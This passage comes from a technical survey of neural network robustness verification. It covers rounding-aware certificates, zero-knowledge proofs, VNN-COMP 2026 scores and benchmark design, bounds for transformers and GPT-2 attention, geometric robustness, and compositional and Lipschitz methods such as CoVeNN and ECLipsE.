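Before deployment, one can tighten these terms by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. The table compares certified accuracy with that of GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic.

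| Network | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, rounding included | With measurements | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, rounding included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |

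The comparison favours Murray's method in one respect, because training kept the networks' Lipschitz constants small. It favours GPUPoly in others, because GPUPoly had a smaller perturbation set to cover and did not count all of its rounding errors. The loss depends on more than network size. The CIFAR-10 and character networks have the same architecture, but the error terms are larger for CIFAR-10 because its images have a much larger norm relative to the certified radius.

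Neither tool certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program, so it could still contain the kind of bug that Tobler and colleagues found.

### Proving robustness without revealing the model

A company can show that its model is robust without publishing the weights by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces another party that a computation on secret data gave a stated result. These proofs use whole numbers in a finite range, so fractions lose more precision than they do in floating point. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier protocols for certifying networks overlooked this loss and could accept false certificates.

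Azkaban performs interval analysis with operations that account for rounding. It handles fully connected and convolutional networks, and the paper describes it as the first zero-knowledge system for certifying robustness. For individual fairness, a related property, it cut total proof time by a factor of up to 100 compared with the best earlier protocol. Because its bounds are intervals, it will probably work best on networks trained with interval bounds.

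### The size of checked networks

The MNIST classifier of Isac and colleagues has 1,750 neurons, the most of any network with a checked proof in these experiments. The CIFAR-10 network of Tobler and colleagues has fewer neurons but about 1.8 million weights. Results without such checks cover networks about a thousand times larger by either measure. Gowal and colleagues computed interval bounds for a network with 1.8 million neurons, and LipNeXt certified images using a network with two billion parameters.

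The gap will be hard to close for proof trees, because the proofs grow with the search and Marabou must switch off some of its optimisations to produce them. It should be easier to close for Lipschitz certificates. Murray's version of Gram iteration uses 64-bit arithmetic and bounds the rounding error, and it cut the time needed to compute the CIFAR-10 constants from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. It has handled a network with 5,120 hidden neurons, but extending the guarantee to LipNeXt would require verified code and a theory for LipNeXt's other layer types.

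## How large a network can be verified: competitions and large architectures (2020–2026)

Papers on verification use different hardware, time limits and perturbation sets, so the network sizes they report are hard to compare. The VNN-COMP competition has run verifiers on a common set of problems every year since 2020. In the seventh edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026, α,β-CROWN finished first of 13 tools and found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

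### Rules and ranking

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related problems are grouped into a benchmark, whose proposer chooses the time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team can choose 64 virtual processors without a GPU, 32 with a 24 GB GPU, or 8 with a 16 GB GPU. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the 24 GB GPU.

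A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the tool is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 problems as much weight as one with 1,080. They set negative totals to 0.

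For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample, and if it is valid, the reported proofs are wrong. Earlier editions tolerated small violations of the constraints, so a proof and a counterexample could in principle both count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a stricter check, in which the input must lie exactly inside the perturbation set. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the counterexample still earns points but cannot refute another tool's proof.

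The next table shows selected tools. The 2025 places, out of seven, come from Kaulen and colleagues. The other columns cover the 2026 main track, where the maximum score was 2,400. "Penalties" counts wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score | Problems settled | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
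| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |

NeuralSAT missed third place because of the penalties. It settled 89% of the problems on a text benchmark, but 86 penalties reduced its score there to 0. Without its penalties on that benchmark and one other, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT.

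Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound on a GPU. It settled one more TinyImageNet problem than α,β-CROWN and received no penalties.

### How the choice of problems shapes the scores

The share of problems a tool settles differs from certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of 200 problems, but that figure counts 33 counterexamples as well as 127 proofs. It also leaves out the easiest images, because the benchmark's proposers had already removed every image that plain CROWN could certify.

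The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, show the effect of this filter. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branch-and-bound. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it found 68 counterexamples but no proofs. On an unfiltered malware classification benchmark, it settled 149 of 150 problems. It settled 46% of the whole main track, so almost half of the competition's problems don't need branch-and-bound.

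The vision transformer benchmark also excludes almost every image on which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received the full score, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT's other 77 proofs may be correct. But ACT settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems, and on a benchmark with eight known false properties, it was penalized on seven. As noted earlier, Marabou's 2023 proofs on the transformer benchmark were unsound. Until another tool confirms ACT's result, 123 is the safer count of verified problems.

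Time limits also favour certain problems. The limit was 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-100 and 20 seconds on the text benchmark. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, argue that the competition has focused on instances that tools can solve within tens of seconds, and that developers have optimised their verifiers for them. They ran α,β-CROWN with different limits on networks that had not been trained for verification:

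| Network | ReLU neurons | Proved, 10 s limit | Proved, 2,000 s limit | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 33% | 40% | 90% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 35% | 37% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 34% | 42% | 62% |

Allowing 200 times as much time added only two to eight percentage points, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons to split.

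Other methods can do better on such problems. On the 500-neuron network, nnenum proved robustness for 49% of the images, but took an average of 4,995 seconds per image. Liao and colleagues run α,β-CROWN briefly and then solve many small mixed-integer programs, each treating only a few important ReLUs exactly. This lowered the share of undecided images on their hard networks from 20–58% to 8–15%, taking 46–417 seconds per image on average.

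The 2026 competition added a benchmark of hard problems. The benchmark's proposer trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. About 5% of the runs timed out. The benchmark uses ten images per network, including three from the timeouts and three from the runs that took more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of these 60 problems, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

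### Parameters and perturbed inputs

The number of parameters is a poor guide to a benchmark's difficulty. The next table shows the share of problems settled in 2026. The lattice networks compute a piecewise linear function of two inputs, and the stability benchmark concerns the controller of a simulated quadrotor.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
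|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% | 31.5% |
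| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | – |

VGG16 has almost two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet four tools settled at least 83% of its problems. About three quarters of its parameters are in one fully connected layer, where they mainly increase memory use.

The number of pixels that may change matters more. VGG16's first layer applies 3 × 3 filters, so changing one pixel affects at most 9 of the 50,176 positions in that layer and 25 in the next. Neurons at all other positions in these layers stay constant and need no relaxation. Some of the 18 problems let every pixel change, but the benchmark's description gives no radius for them. The perfect score therefore does not show that VGG16 is robust at the radii used for smaller networks.

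The lattice networks reach 67 million parameters because their designer stacked several computation paths into one fully connected network, and many of the weights are zero. They have only two inputs, so a verifier can also split the input square directly. The quadrotor network is tiny, but each of its 80 properties must hold over a region of states instead of a small ball around one state. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 properties that are true.

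### What makes transformers hard

A transformer turns a text or an image into a sequence of vectors, one for each word fragment or image patch (*token*). Its attention layers compute three further vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. The *softmax* function turns a token's scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

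$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

The layer's output for the token is the average of all the value vectors with these weights.

In the networks discussed so far, a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers. In attention, both factors of a product depend on the input. Take the two weighted sums of the two-neuron example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Their product is x₁² − x₂², which stays between −1 and 1 on the square, but intervals give −4 to 4. Linear bounds follow from the ranges of the sums:

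$$(z_1+2)(z_2+2) \ge 0, \qquad (2-z_1)(2-z_2) \ge 0 .$$

Multiplying out gives z₁z₂ ≥ −4x₁ − 4 and z₁z₂ ≥ 4x₁ − 4. Either inequality alone gives a lower bound of −8 on the product, while their average gives −4. The weights used to combine them therefore affect how tight the bound is, as the slopes do in α-CROWN. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two kinds of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for these inner products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

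Case splitting also helps less for a product than for a ReLU, where one split removes the error. Splitting the product at z₁ = 0 raises the best bound of this kind only from −4 to about −2.7. More splits reduce the error further but never remove it, because a product of two variables is not linear on any box.

Softmax adds a division, and each weight depends on every score. Suppose two scores each lie between −1 and 1. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives an upper bound of 3.7 on each weight, although no weight can exceed 1. The correct range for each weight is 0.12 to 0.88. Even with these ranges, a verifier loses precision if it doesn't enforce the constraint that the weights add up to 1. For example, if both of the values being weighted equal 1, the output is always 1, but the separate ranges only bound it between 0.24 and 1.76. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), one of several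 recent attempts at tighter bounds, optimises over the softmax exactly.

Layer normalization causes a similar problem because it subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, both of which change with the input. If the standard deviation can come close to zero, the bound on the quotient becomes very large. Batch normalization uses a mean and standard deviation fixed after training, so it is linear at test time. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalization for this reason. They also have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and classify about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proofs hold for ε = 1/255.

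Verifiers can handle larger transformers when few inputs vary. One competition benchmark contains image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some built from vision transformers. A generator produces an image of a road scene from five numbers, and a second network estimates the distance to the car in the image. The property to verify is that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in eight of them.

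### Language models

Text has no natural counterpart to a small change in an image's brightness, but a person can replace a word with a synonym. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) uses such substitutions to motivate a framework for formal fairness certificates. Verifiers based on bound propagation usually enclose the *embeddings* (word vectors) of the possible replacements in a continuous set.

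The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, does this for whole sentences. One of its datasets contains questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other contains medical queries. The proposers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by paraphrasing with a language model. They used the network Sentence-BERT to turn the variants into vectors, and took the smallest box around them in a 30-dimensional space as the perturbation set. The verifier must show that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer everywhere in this box.

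α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. These are proofs about the small classifier. They do not cover Sentence-BERT, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be a vector that no sentence produces. The benchmark accounts for almost a third of the problems in the main track, so a high total says little about language models.

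*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies interval bounds to recurrent computations, which process a sequence one step at a time, with no fixed limit on the sequence's length.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of the attention in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but not of the text the model produces. Researchers often examine what an attention head does on a single input, and this method checks whether the finding holds for all nearby inputs. The tests used five samples of eight tokens each and covered all 12 heads at all eight positions, for a total of 480 queries at each radius.

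Extending the bounds from the first layer to the second took a lot of computation. The zonotope method needed 6,144 backward passes per perturbation point, one for each of the 768 numbers that describe each of the eight tokens. It then kept the 128 largest noise terms for each token and merged the rest. CROWN gave better results than intervals on small models but worse results on GPT-2. The tests also covered the second layer of GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so bounds on two of them do not determine which word the model predicts next.

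*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that logical solvers and abstract interpretation so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that proving individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. NeuralSAT's developers are working towards this with ZonoGPT, a method for large GPT models listed among their publications in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) provides a weaker guarantee, since it bounds a probability instead of covering every input.

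### Rotations and other geometric changes

Rotating a picture changes thousands of pixel values, but they all depend on one number, the angle. A verifier loses this connection if it gives every pixel its own range. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark treats small camera movements this way, so its perturbations are minute, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 problems.

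Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, search over the geometric parameters themselves. With one parameter, the idea is the same as for a Lipschitz certificate. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L per degree and that the program has computed it at the angles a and b. Everywhere between them,

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{m(a)+m(b)}{2} - \frac{L\,(b-a)}{2} .$$

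If the margin is 3 at −10° and 2 at 10°, with L = 0.4, the bound is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is inconclusive. If the margin at 0° is 2.4, the bounds for the two halves are 0.7 and 0.2. Both are positive, so three runs of the network are enough to prove it robust over the whole range.

With several parameters, such as an angle, a scale and a shift, the method places a Hilbert curve through the parameter space. This is a line that folds so densely that it passes through every point of a cube, while nearby points on the line stay close together in the cube. The search then has only one variable t, the position on the line. For d parameters, the margin g(t) satisfies a *Hölder condition*:

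$$|g(s) - g(t)| \;\le\; H\,|s-t|^{1/d} .$$

Each evaluation is an ordinary run of the network, so the method never stores ranges for hidden neurons and works with any architecture. But the exponent 1/d limits how many parameters it can handle. Halving the error term requires dividing the step length by 2ᵈ, which is 8 for three parameters and 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ if every value in an ImageNet picture may change independently.

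The guarantee depends on H, which the program estimates and refines during the search. In the example above, the largest slope between the computed margins is only 0.06 per degree. If the program used L = 0.4 but the true constant were 0.6, the correct bound for the right half would be −0.8, and the margin could fall below zero between 0° and 10°. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio state conditions under which their method is sound. When these conditions don't hold, the search can converge to a local minimum and wrongly report that the network is robust. They use heuristics to reduce this risk, and found no incorrect results on problems from SoundnessBench and VNN-COMP.

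On ImageNet, they applied the method to residual networks with 34 to 152 layers and to vision transformers. They also validated large video classifiers on long sequences of frames, which they describe as a first. DeepPoly's earlier proofs for rotations need no estimated constant but cover much smaller networks.

### The largest networks

The table lists the largest results of each kind, including the ImageNet certificates from intervals, Lipschitz constants and sampling. Proofs marked "real arithmetic" do not account for rounding in the deployed network.

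| Network | Size | Perturbation | Method | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million parameters | One pixel to all pixels, radius not stated | Branch-and-bound | Proof, real arithmetic | 18 of 18 proved |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | All pixels, L∞ | Branch-and-bound | Proof, real arithmetic | 139 proved and 39 refuted of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 parameters | All pixels, L∞ 1/255 | Branch-and-bound | Proof, real arithmetic | 123 of 200 proved |
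| Interval-trained network, ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1.8 million neurons, 8 million parameters | All pixels, L∞ 1/255 | Intervals | Proof, real arithmetic | 6.13% certified accuracy |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 2 billion parameters | All pixels, L2 36/255 | Lipschitz constant | Proof, real arithmetic | 41.2% certified accuracy |
| Denoiser and transformer, ImageNet | 857 million parameters | All pixels, L2 0.5 | Randomized smoothing | 99.9% confidence, for the majority vote | 71.1% certified accuracy |
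| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 152 layers | A few geometric parameters | Hölder optimisation | Sound only under stated conditions | Robustness validated for individual images |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 parameters | Box in 30 dimensions | Branch-and-bound | Proof for the classifier, without the embedding network | 418 proved and 662 refuted of 1,080 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million parameters | Neighbourhoods of eight-token inputs | Zonotopes | Proof about attention in two of 12 layers | 480 queries tested at each radius |

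## Splitting the network into parts and the work across GPUs (2020–2026)

A verifier that runs on a GPU can run out of memory long before it reaches its time limit. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on CIFAR-10 residual networks of increasing depth, using a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Both verifiers finished all ten problems for networks with up to nine residual blocks, but ran out of memory on all ten for a network with twelve. Running them on the CPU, with 128 GB of RAM, did not help, because either the operating system stopped the program or a single bounding pass took more than 30 minutes.

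### What fills the memory

A verifier stores the network's weights, CROWN's coefficient matrices and, if it uses α-CROWN, the slopes of the lower lines. The coefficient matrices of a convolutional network can be far larger than its weights.

The verifier keeps a separate slope for every combination of neuron, output being bounded and open case in the current batch, so the number of slopes depends on the search as well as the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons, whose weights fill about 1.5 MB. A search in batches of 512 cases used 212 MB of GPU memory, and one in batches of 4,096 used 1,537 MB, nearly all of it for slopes.

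Shrinking the batch saves memory without loosening any bound, but it slows the search. A smaller batch no longer helps once a single case does not fit in memory, as seems to have happened with the twelve-block network. Verification then requires a smaller network, a way to process the network in parts, or more than one GPU.

### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), an earlier paper by Elboher, makes the network smaller by merging neurons. It states the property as a claim that one output stays below a threshold, and builds a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network stays below the threshold, so does the original. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the procedure:

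1. Split each hidden neuron into up to four copies. In each copy, all outgoing weights have the same sign, and raising the copy's value either always raises the final output or always lowers it.
2. Merge copies of the same kind within a layer. Add up their outgoing weights. For each incoming weight, keep the larger value if the copies raise the output and the smaller value if they lower it.
3. Verify the smaller network. If it produces a counterexample, run the original network on that input.
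4. If the original network does not violate the property there, undo some of the merges and verify again.

In the two-neuron example, the output to keep below zero is h₁ + h₂ − 2.5. Both neurons raise it, so they can merge. The merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each input, which is safe only if the inputs are never negative. The example therefore uses the shifted inputs u₁ = x₁ + 1 and u₂ = x₂ + 1, which range from 0 to 2. The two weighted sums become u₁ + u₂ − 2 and u₁ − u₂. Taking the larger weights and the larger constant gives ReLU(u₁ + u₂), with an outgoing weight of 2. This neuron contributes up to 8 to the output, so the margin bound is −5.5, far below the −1.5 from intervals. The only possible refinement is to separate the two neurons again.

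Larger networks offer more choice of neurons to merge, but merging can still lose a lot of accuracy. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), one input gives −6 in the original network, 6 after merging two pairs of neurons, and 1 after a partial refinement. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds a second operation, deleting a neuron. It measures how much accuracy each operation loses and uses the false counterexample to estimate which neurons are most worth restoring.

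These merges are loose partly because the smaller network must bound the original on every input, while a robustness proof covers only one perturbation set. Elboher and colleagues' later method for producing checkable proofs instead uses the neurons' ranges over that set.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning inside a network

One can cut a network between layers and verify the pieces in turn instead of shrinking the network. This is a form of *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which software engineers have used since the 1980s. They prove one component correct under an assumption, then prove that the rest of the system meets that assumption. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this reasoning for systems that combine a neural network with ordinary software, and named the choice of assumptions as the main difficulty.

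CoVeNN, the system of Duong, Shriver and colleagues, applies the rule within a single network. Suppose a cut divides the network into N₁, which maps the input to some hidden layer, and N₂, which maps that layer to the margin. Let P be the perturbation set and I a set of values for the hidden layer. Then

$$N_1(x) \in I \;\text{ for all } x \in P, \qquad N_2(z) > 0 \;\text{ for all } z \in I \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad N_2(N_1(x)) > 0 \;\text{ for all } x \in P .$$

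The verifier proves that the outputs of N₁ lie in the set I, and it verifies N₂ assuming that its inputs lie in I. With more cuts, the verifier repeats this step at each cut. It holds only one part in memory at a time.

The cut must capture everything that later layers use. A residual block sends its input along two paths and adds the results at the end, so a cut in the middle of a block has to carry both paths. A cut between blocks carries only one set of values. CoVeNN selects its cuts by four preferences:

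- It cuts at the input of a layer, because existing verifiers accept the resulting pieces.
- It looks for places where few numbers cross the cut, so that I has few dimensions.
- It cuts late in the network, to reduce the error in computing I.
- It makes each part as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are few parts.

For I, CoVeNN uses a box, meaning one lower and one upper limit for each neuron at the cut. Duong and colleagues compute and tighten it as follows:

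1. Propagate bounds through the first part to get a box for its outputs. Use that box as the input set of the next part, and continue to the end. If the margin is positive over the last box, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, return to the first part. For each of its outputs, search by gradient steps for sample inputs that make the value as low or as high as possible.
3. Select the P neurons with the widest ranges, and propose a tighter limit for each. If U_over is the guaranteed upper limit and U_sample the highest value found, the proposed limit is

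$$U_{\text{int}} = U_{\text{sample}} + F\,(U_{\text{over}} - U_{\text{sample}}), \qquad 0 \le F \le 1 .$$

4. Ask the underlying verifier to prove each proposed limit. If it can only show that the neuron exceeds the limit by at most δ, raise the limit by δ. Lower limits work the same way.
5. Do the same for the remaining parts except the last, using each tightened box as the next input set. Then try again to prove the property on the last part. Repeat for up to four rounds.

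The method's proposed limits lie between the sampled extremes and the guaranteed limits. The sampled extremes would usually fail as proposals because samples rarely hit the true extremes, and proposing the guaranteed limits would gain nothing.

The paper's worked example contains a slip at this step. It asks whether y₁ > y₂ for all x₁ between −2 and 2 and all x₂ between −1 and 1. Bound propagation limits the two numbers at the cut to ±5 and ±10, a box too large to prove the property. Sampling reaches ±2 and ±4, so with F = 0.5 the proposed limits are 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 and 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. The paper and the conference slides of Duong and colleagues instead print ±3 and ±5, which would require two different factors, F = 1/3 and F = 1/6. The outcome is the same either way, because the verifier can guarantee ±4 and ±7. The limit of 3.5 rises to 4, the limit of 7 stands, and the resulting box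 is small enough for the proof.

CoVeNN is sound because every input in the perturbation set produces values in the first box, every point of the first box produces values in the second, and so on up to the margin. If the verifier has shown that a neuron exceeds its proposed limit by at most δ, raising the limit by δ makes it valid. Samples only influence which limits CoVeNN tries to prove, so bad samples cannot cause a false proof. The guarantee still depends on the underlying verifier, which may have bugs and assumes real arithmetic.

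CoVeNN is incomplete and returns only "proved" or "unknown". A negative margin at some point in the last part's box does not prove that the network is not robust, because there may be no real input that leads to that point. CoVeNN does not yet use such points, although they could indicate which limits to tighten. To show that a network is not robust, a user has to run a separate attack.

### What CoVeNN proved

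The tests used seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. Four were residual classifiers for CIFAR-10. The other three were variational autoencoders, which compress an image to a small code and reconstruct it. Their properties required the reconstruction to stay close to the original image. Each problem had a one-hour limit on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The table shows how many of the 20 properties each method proved. "Boxes only" is CoVeNN without refinement, and both CoVeNN columns use NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.

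| Network | Layers | Neurons | α,β-CROWN, whole | NeuralSAT, whole | Boxes only | CoVeNN | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 1–2 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
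| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Total of 140 | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 | |

CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as NeuralSAT did on whole networks. The ratio depends on the choice of problems, because Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for networks that current tools could not handle. Splitting a network helps little when the whole network fits in memory. On ResNet6, CoVeNN left the network in one piece and proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT. It also matched NeuralSAT in a separate test of networks with three, six and nine blocks. A GPU with more memory would probably narrow the gap, but Duong and colleagues did not test one.

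ResNet36 has 110 layers and about 1.03 million neurons, but only 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN proved 13 of the 20 properties for this network, all with the coarse boxes from the initial pass and without refinement. Refinement also added no proofs on ResNet12. It doubled the number of proofs on ResNet18 and produced almost all the proofs on the autoencoders, which have a narrow middle layer where few values cross the cut. On the base autoencoder, refinement took about two rounds on average.

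CoVeNN's results also depend on its refinement settings. It proved 83 properties with 64 proposed neurons per round and 95 with 128. With 256 it proved only 91 or 92, because checking so many limits used up the hour. Raising F from 1/3 to 1/2 changed the total by about one. Duong and colleagues tuned these settings on the same 140 problems that they report, so 95 may slightly overstate CoVeNN's performance. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, the total was 59. Nearly all of the difference came from the autoencoders, which use a layer type that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support.

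No tool found a counterexample to any of the 140 properties, and 42 remained undecided in every configuration. Since CoVeNN cannot refute a property, it is unclear how many of the 42 are false.

### What a box leaves out

CoVeNN could never prove the true property in the two-neuron example if it cut the network at the hidden layer. The tightest possible box at that layer is [0, 2] × [0, 2], which gives the same margin bound of −1.5 as interval propagation. These limits are exact, so sampling finds the same ones and refinement cannot tighten them, no matter how powerful the verifier for each part is.

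The assume-guarantee rule itself allows any set I. If the assumption also included h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, the last part would give a bound of 0.5 immediately. Multi-neuron relaxations also require finding such inequalities. Lagrangian decomposition, described earlier, cuts networks into blocks too, but its multipliers link the blocks and raise the bound in this example to −0.5.

A narrower cut avoids the loss. Suppose the network first computes s = h₁ + h₂ and then 2.5 − s. A cut at s carries a single number, and the box 0 ≤ s ≤ 2 describes it completely, so the proof succeeds. This is why CoVeNN tends to cut the network where few numbers cross.

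The position of a cut can matter as much as its width. In the earlier example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) is applied ten times to inputs between −1 and 1. The true range is ±32, but interval arithmetic gives ±1,024. A cut after the fifth step gives the box ±8, which the last five steps enlarge to ±64. A cut after the fourth step gives ±4 and preserves the true final range of ±32, because four steps simply multiply each input by 4. Cutting after every step is the same as interval arithmetic. CoVeNN therefore lies between interval propagation and whole-network verification, and it favors few, large parts to stay as close to whole-network verification as memory allows.

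### A chain of small Lipschitz problems

When bounding Lipschitz constants, the parts of a network can exchange more information than a box (a range for each neuron) with only moderate computation. Multiplying the layers' separate constants usually gives a value far too large for an ordinary network. A 2019 method called LipSDP gets a much tighter bound by putting all layers into one semidefinite program, but that program becomes very slow to solve as the network gets deeper. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) breaks the program into a chain of small problems, one for each layer.

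LipSDP relies on the fact that an activation function has a limited slope. For a ReLU, if the input changes by Δv and the output by Δz, then Δz lies between 0 and Δv, so Δz(Δz − Δv) ≤ 0. Multiplying this inequality by a number λ ≥ 0 for each neuron and adding everything up leads to one large matrix that must be positive definite. Its only non-zero blocks lie on the diagonal and right beside it, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xu and Sivaranjani eliminate the blocks one after another. For slopes between 0 and 1, this gives

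$$M_0 = I, \qquad M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^{\top} \Lambda_i, \qquad K = \sqrt{\sigma_{\max}\bigl(W_N M_{N-1}^{-1} W_N^{\top}\bigr)} .$$

Here Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix with that layer's multipliers, σ_max is the largest singular value, and K is the bound on the Lipschitz constant. Xu and Sivaranjani call Mᵢ the *messenger matrix* because it is all that one layer passes to the next. If two inputs are a distance r apart, the difference Δ between their values at layer i satisfies ΔᵀMᵢΔ ≤ r². Each layer therefore passes on an ellipsoid that bounds this difference and can represent how neurons vary together.

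In the two-neuron example, W₁W₁ᵀ is twice the identity matrix. With both multipliers equal to 1, M₁ is half the identity matrix and K = 2, which is the exact constant. Every input in the square is within √2 of the centre, so the ellipsoid at the hidden layer is the disc h₁² + h₂² ≤ 4. On that disc, h₁ + h₂ is at most 2√2, so the margin is at least −0.33. This still does not prove the property, but it is much better than the −1.5 from the tightest box. The remaining error comes from replacing the square with the larger disc around it.

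For fixed multipliers, the chain of small conditions is equivalent to the large one. But the algorithm chooses the multipliers layer by layer, picking the values that look best given the next layer's weights, and does not revise them later. The result is always a valid upper bound on the constant, but it may be higher than the best bound from the large program.

Three versions trade tightness for speed. One solves a small semidefinite program with a separate multiplier for each neuron, and another uses a single multiplier per layer. The fastest version uses a formula for that single multiplier,

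$$\lambda_i = \frac{2}{\sigma_{\max}\bigl(W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^{\top}\bigr)},$$

and solves no optimisation problem at all. In every version, the running time grows in proportion to the number of layers.

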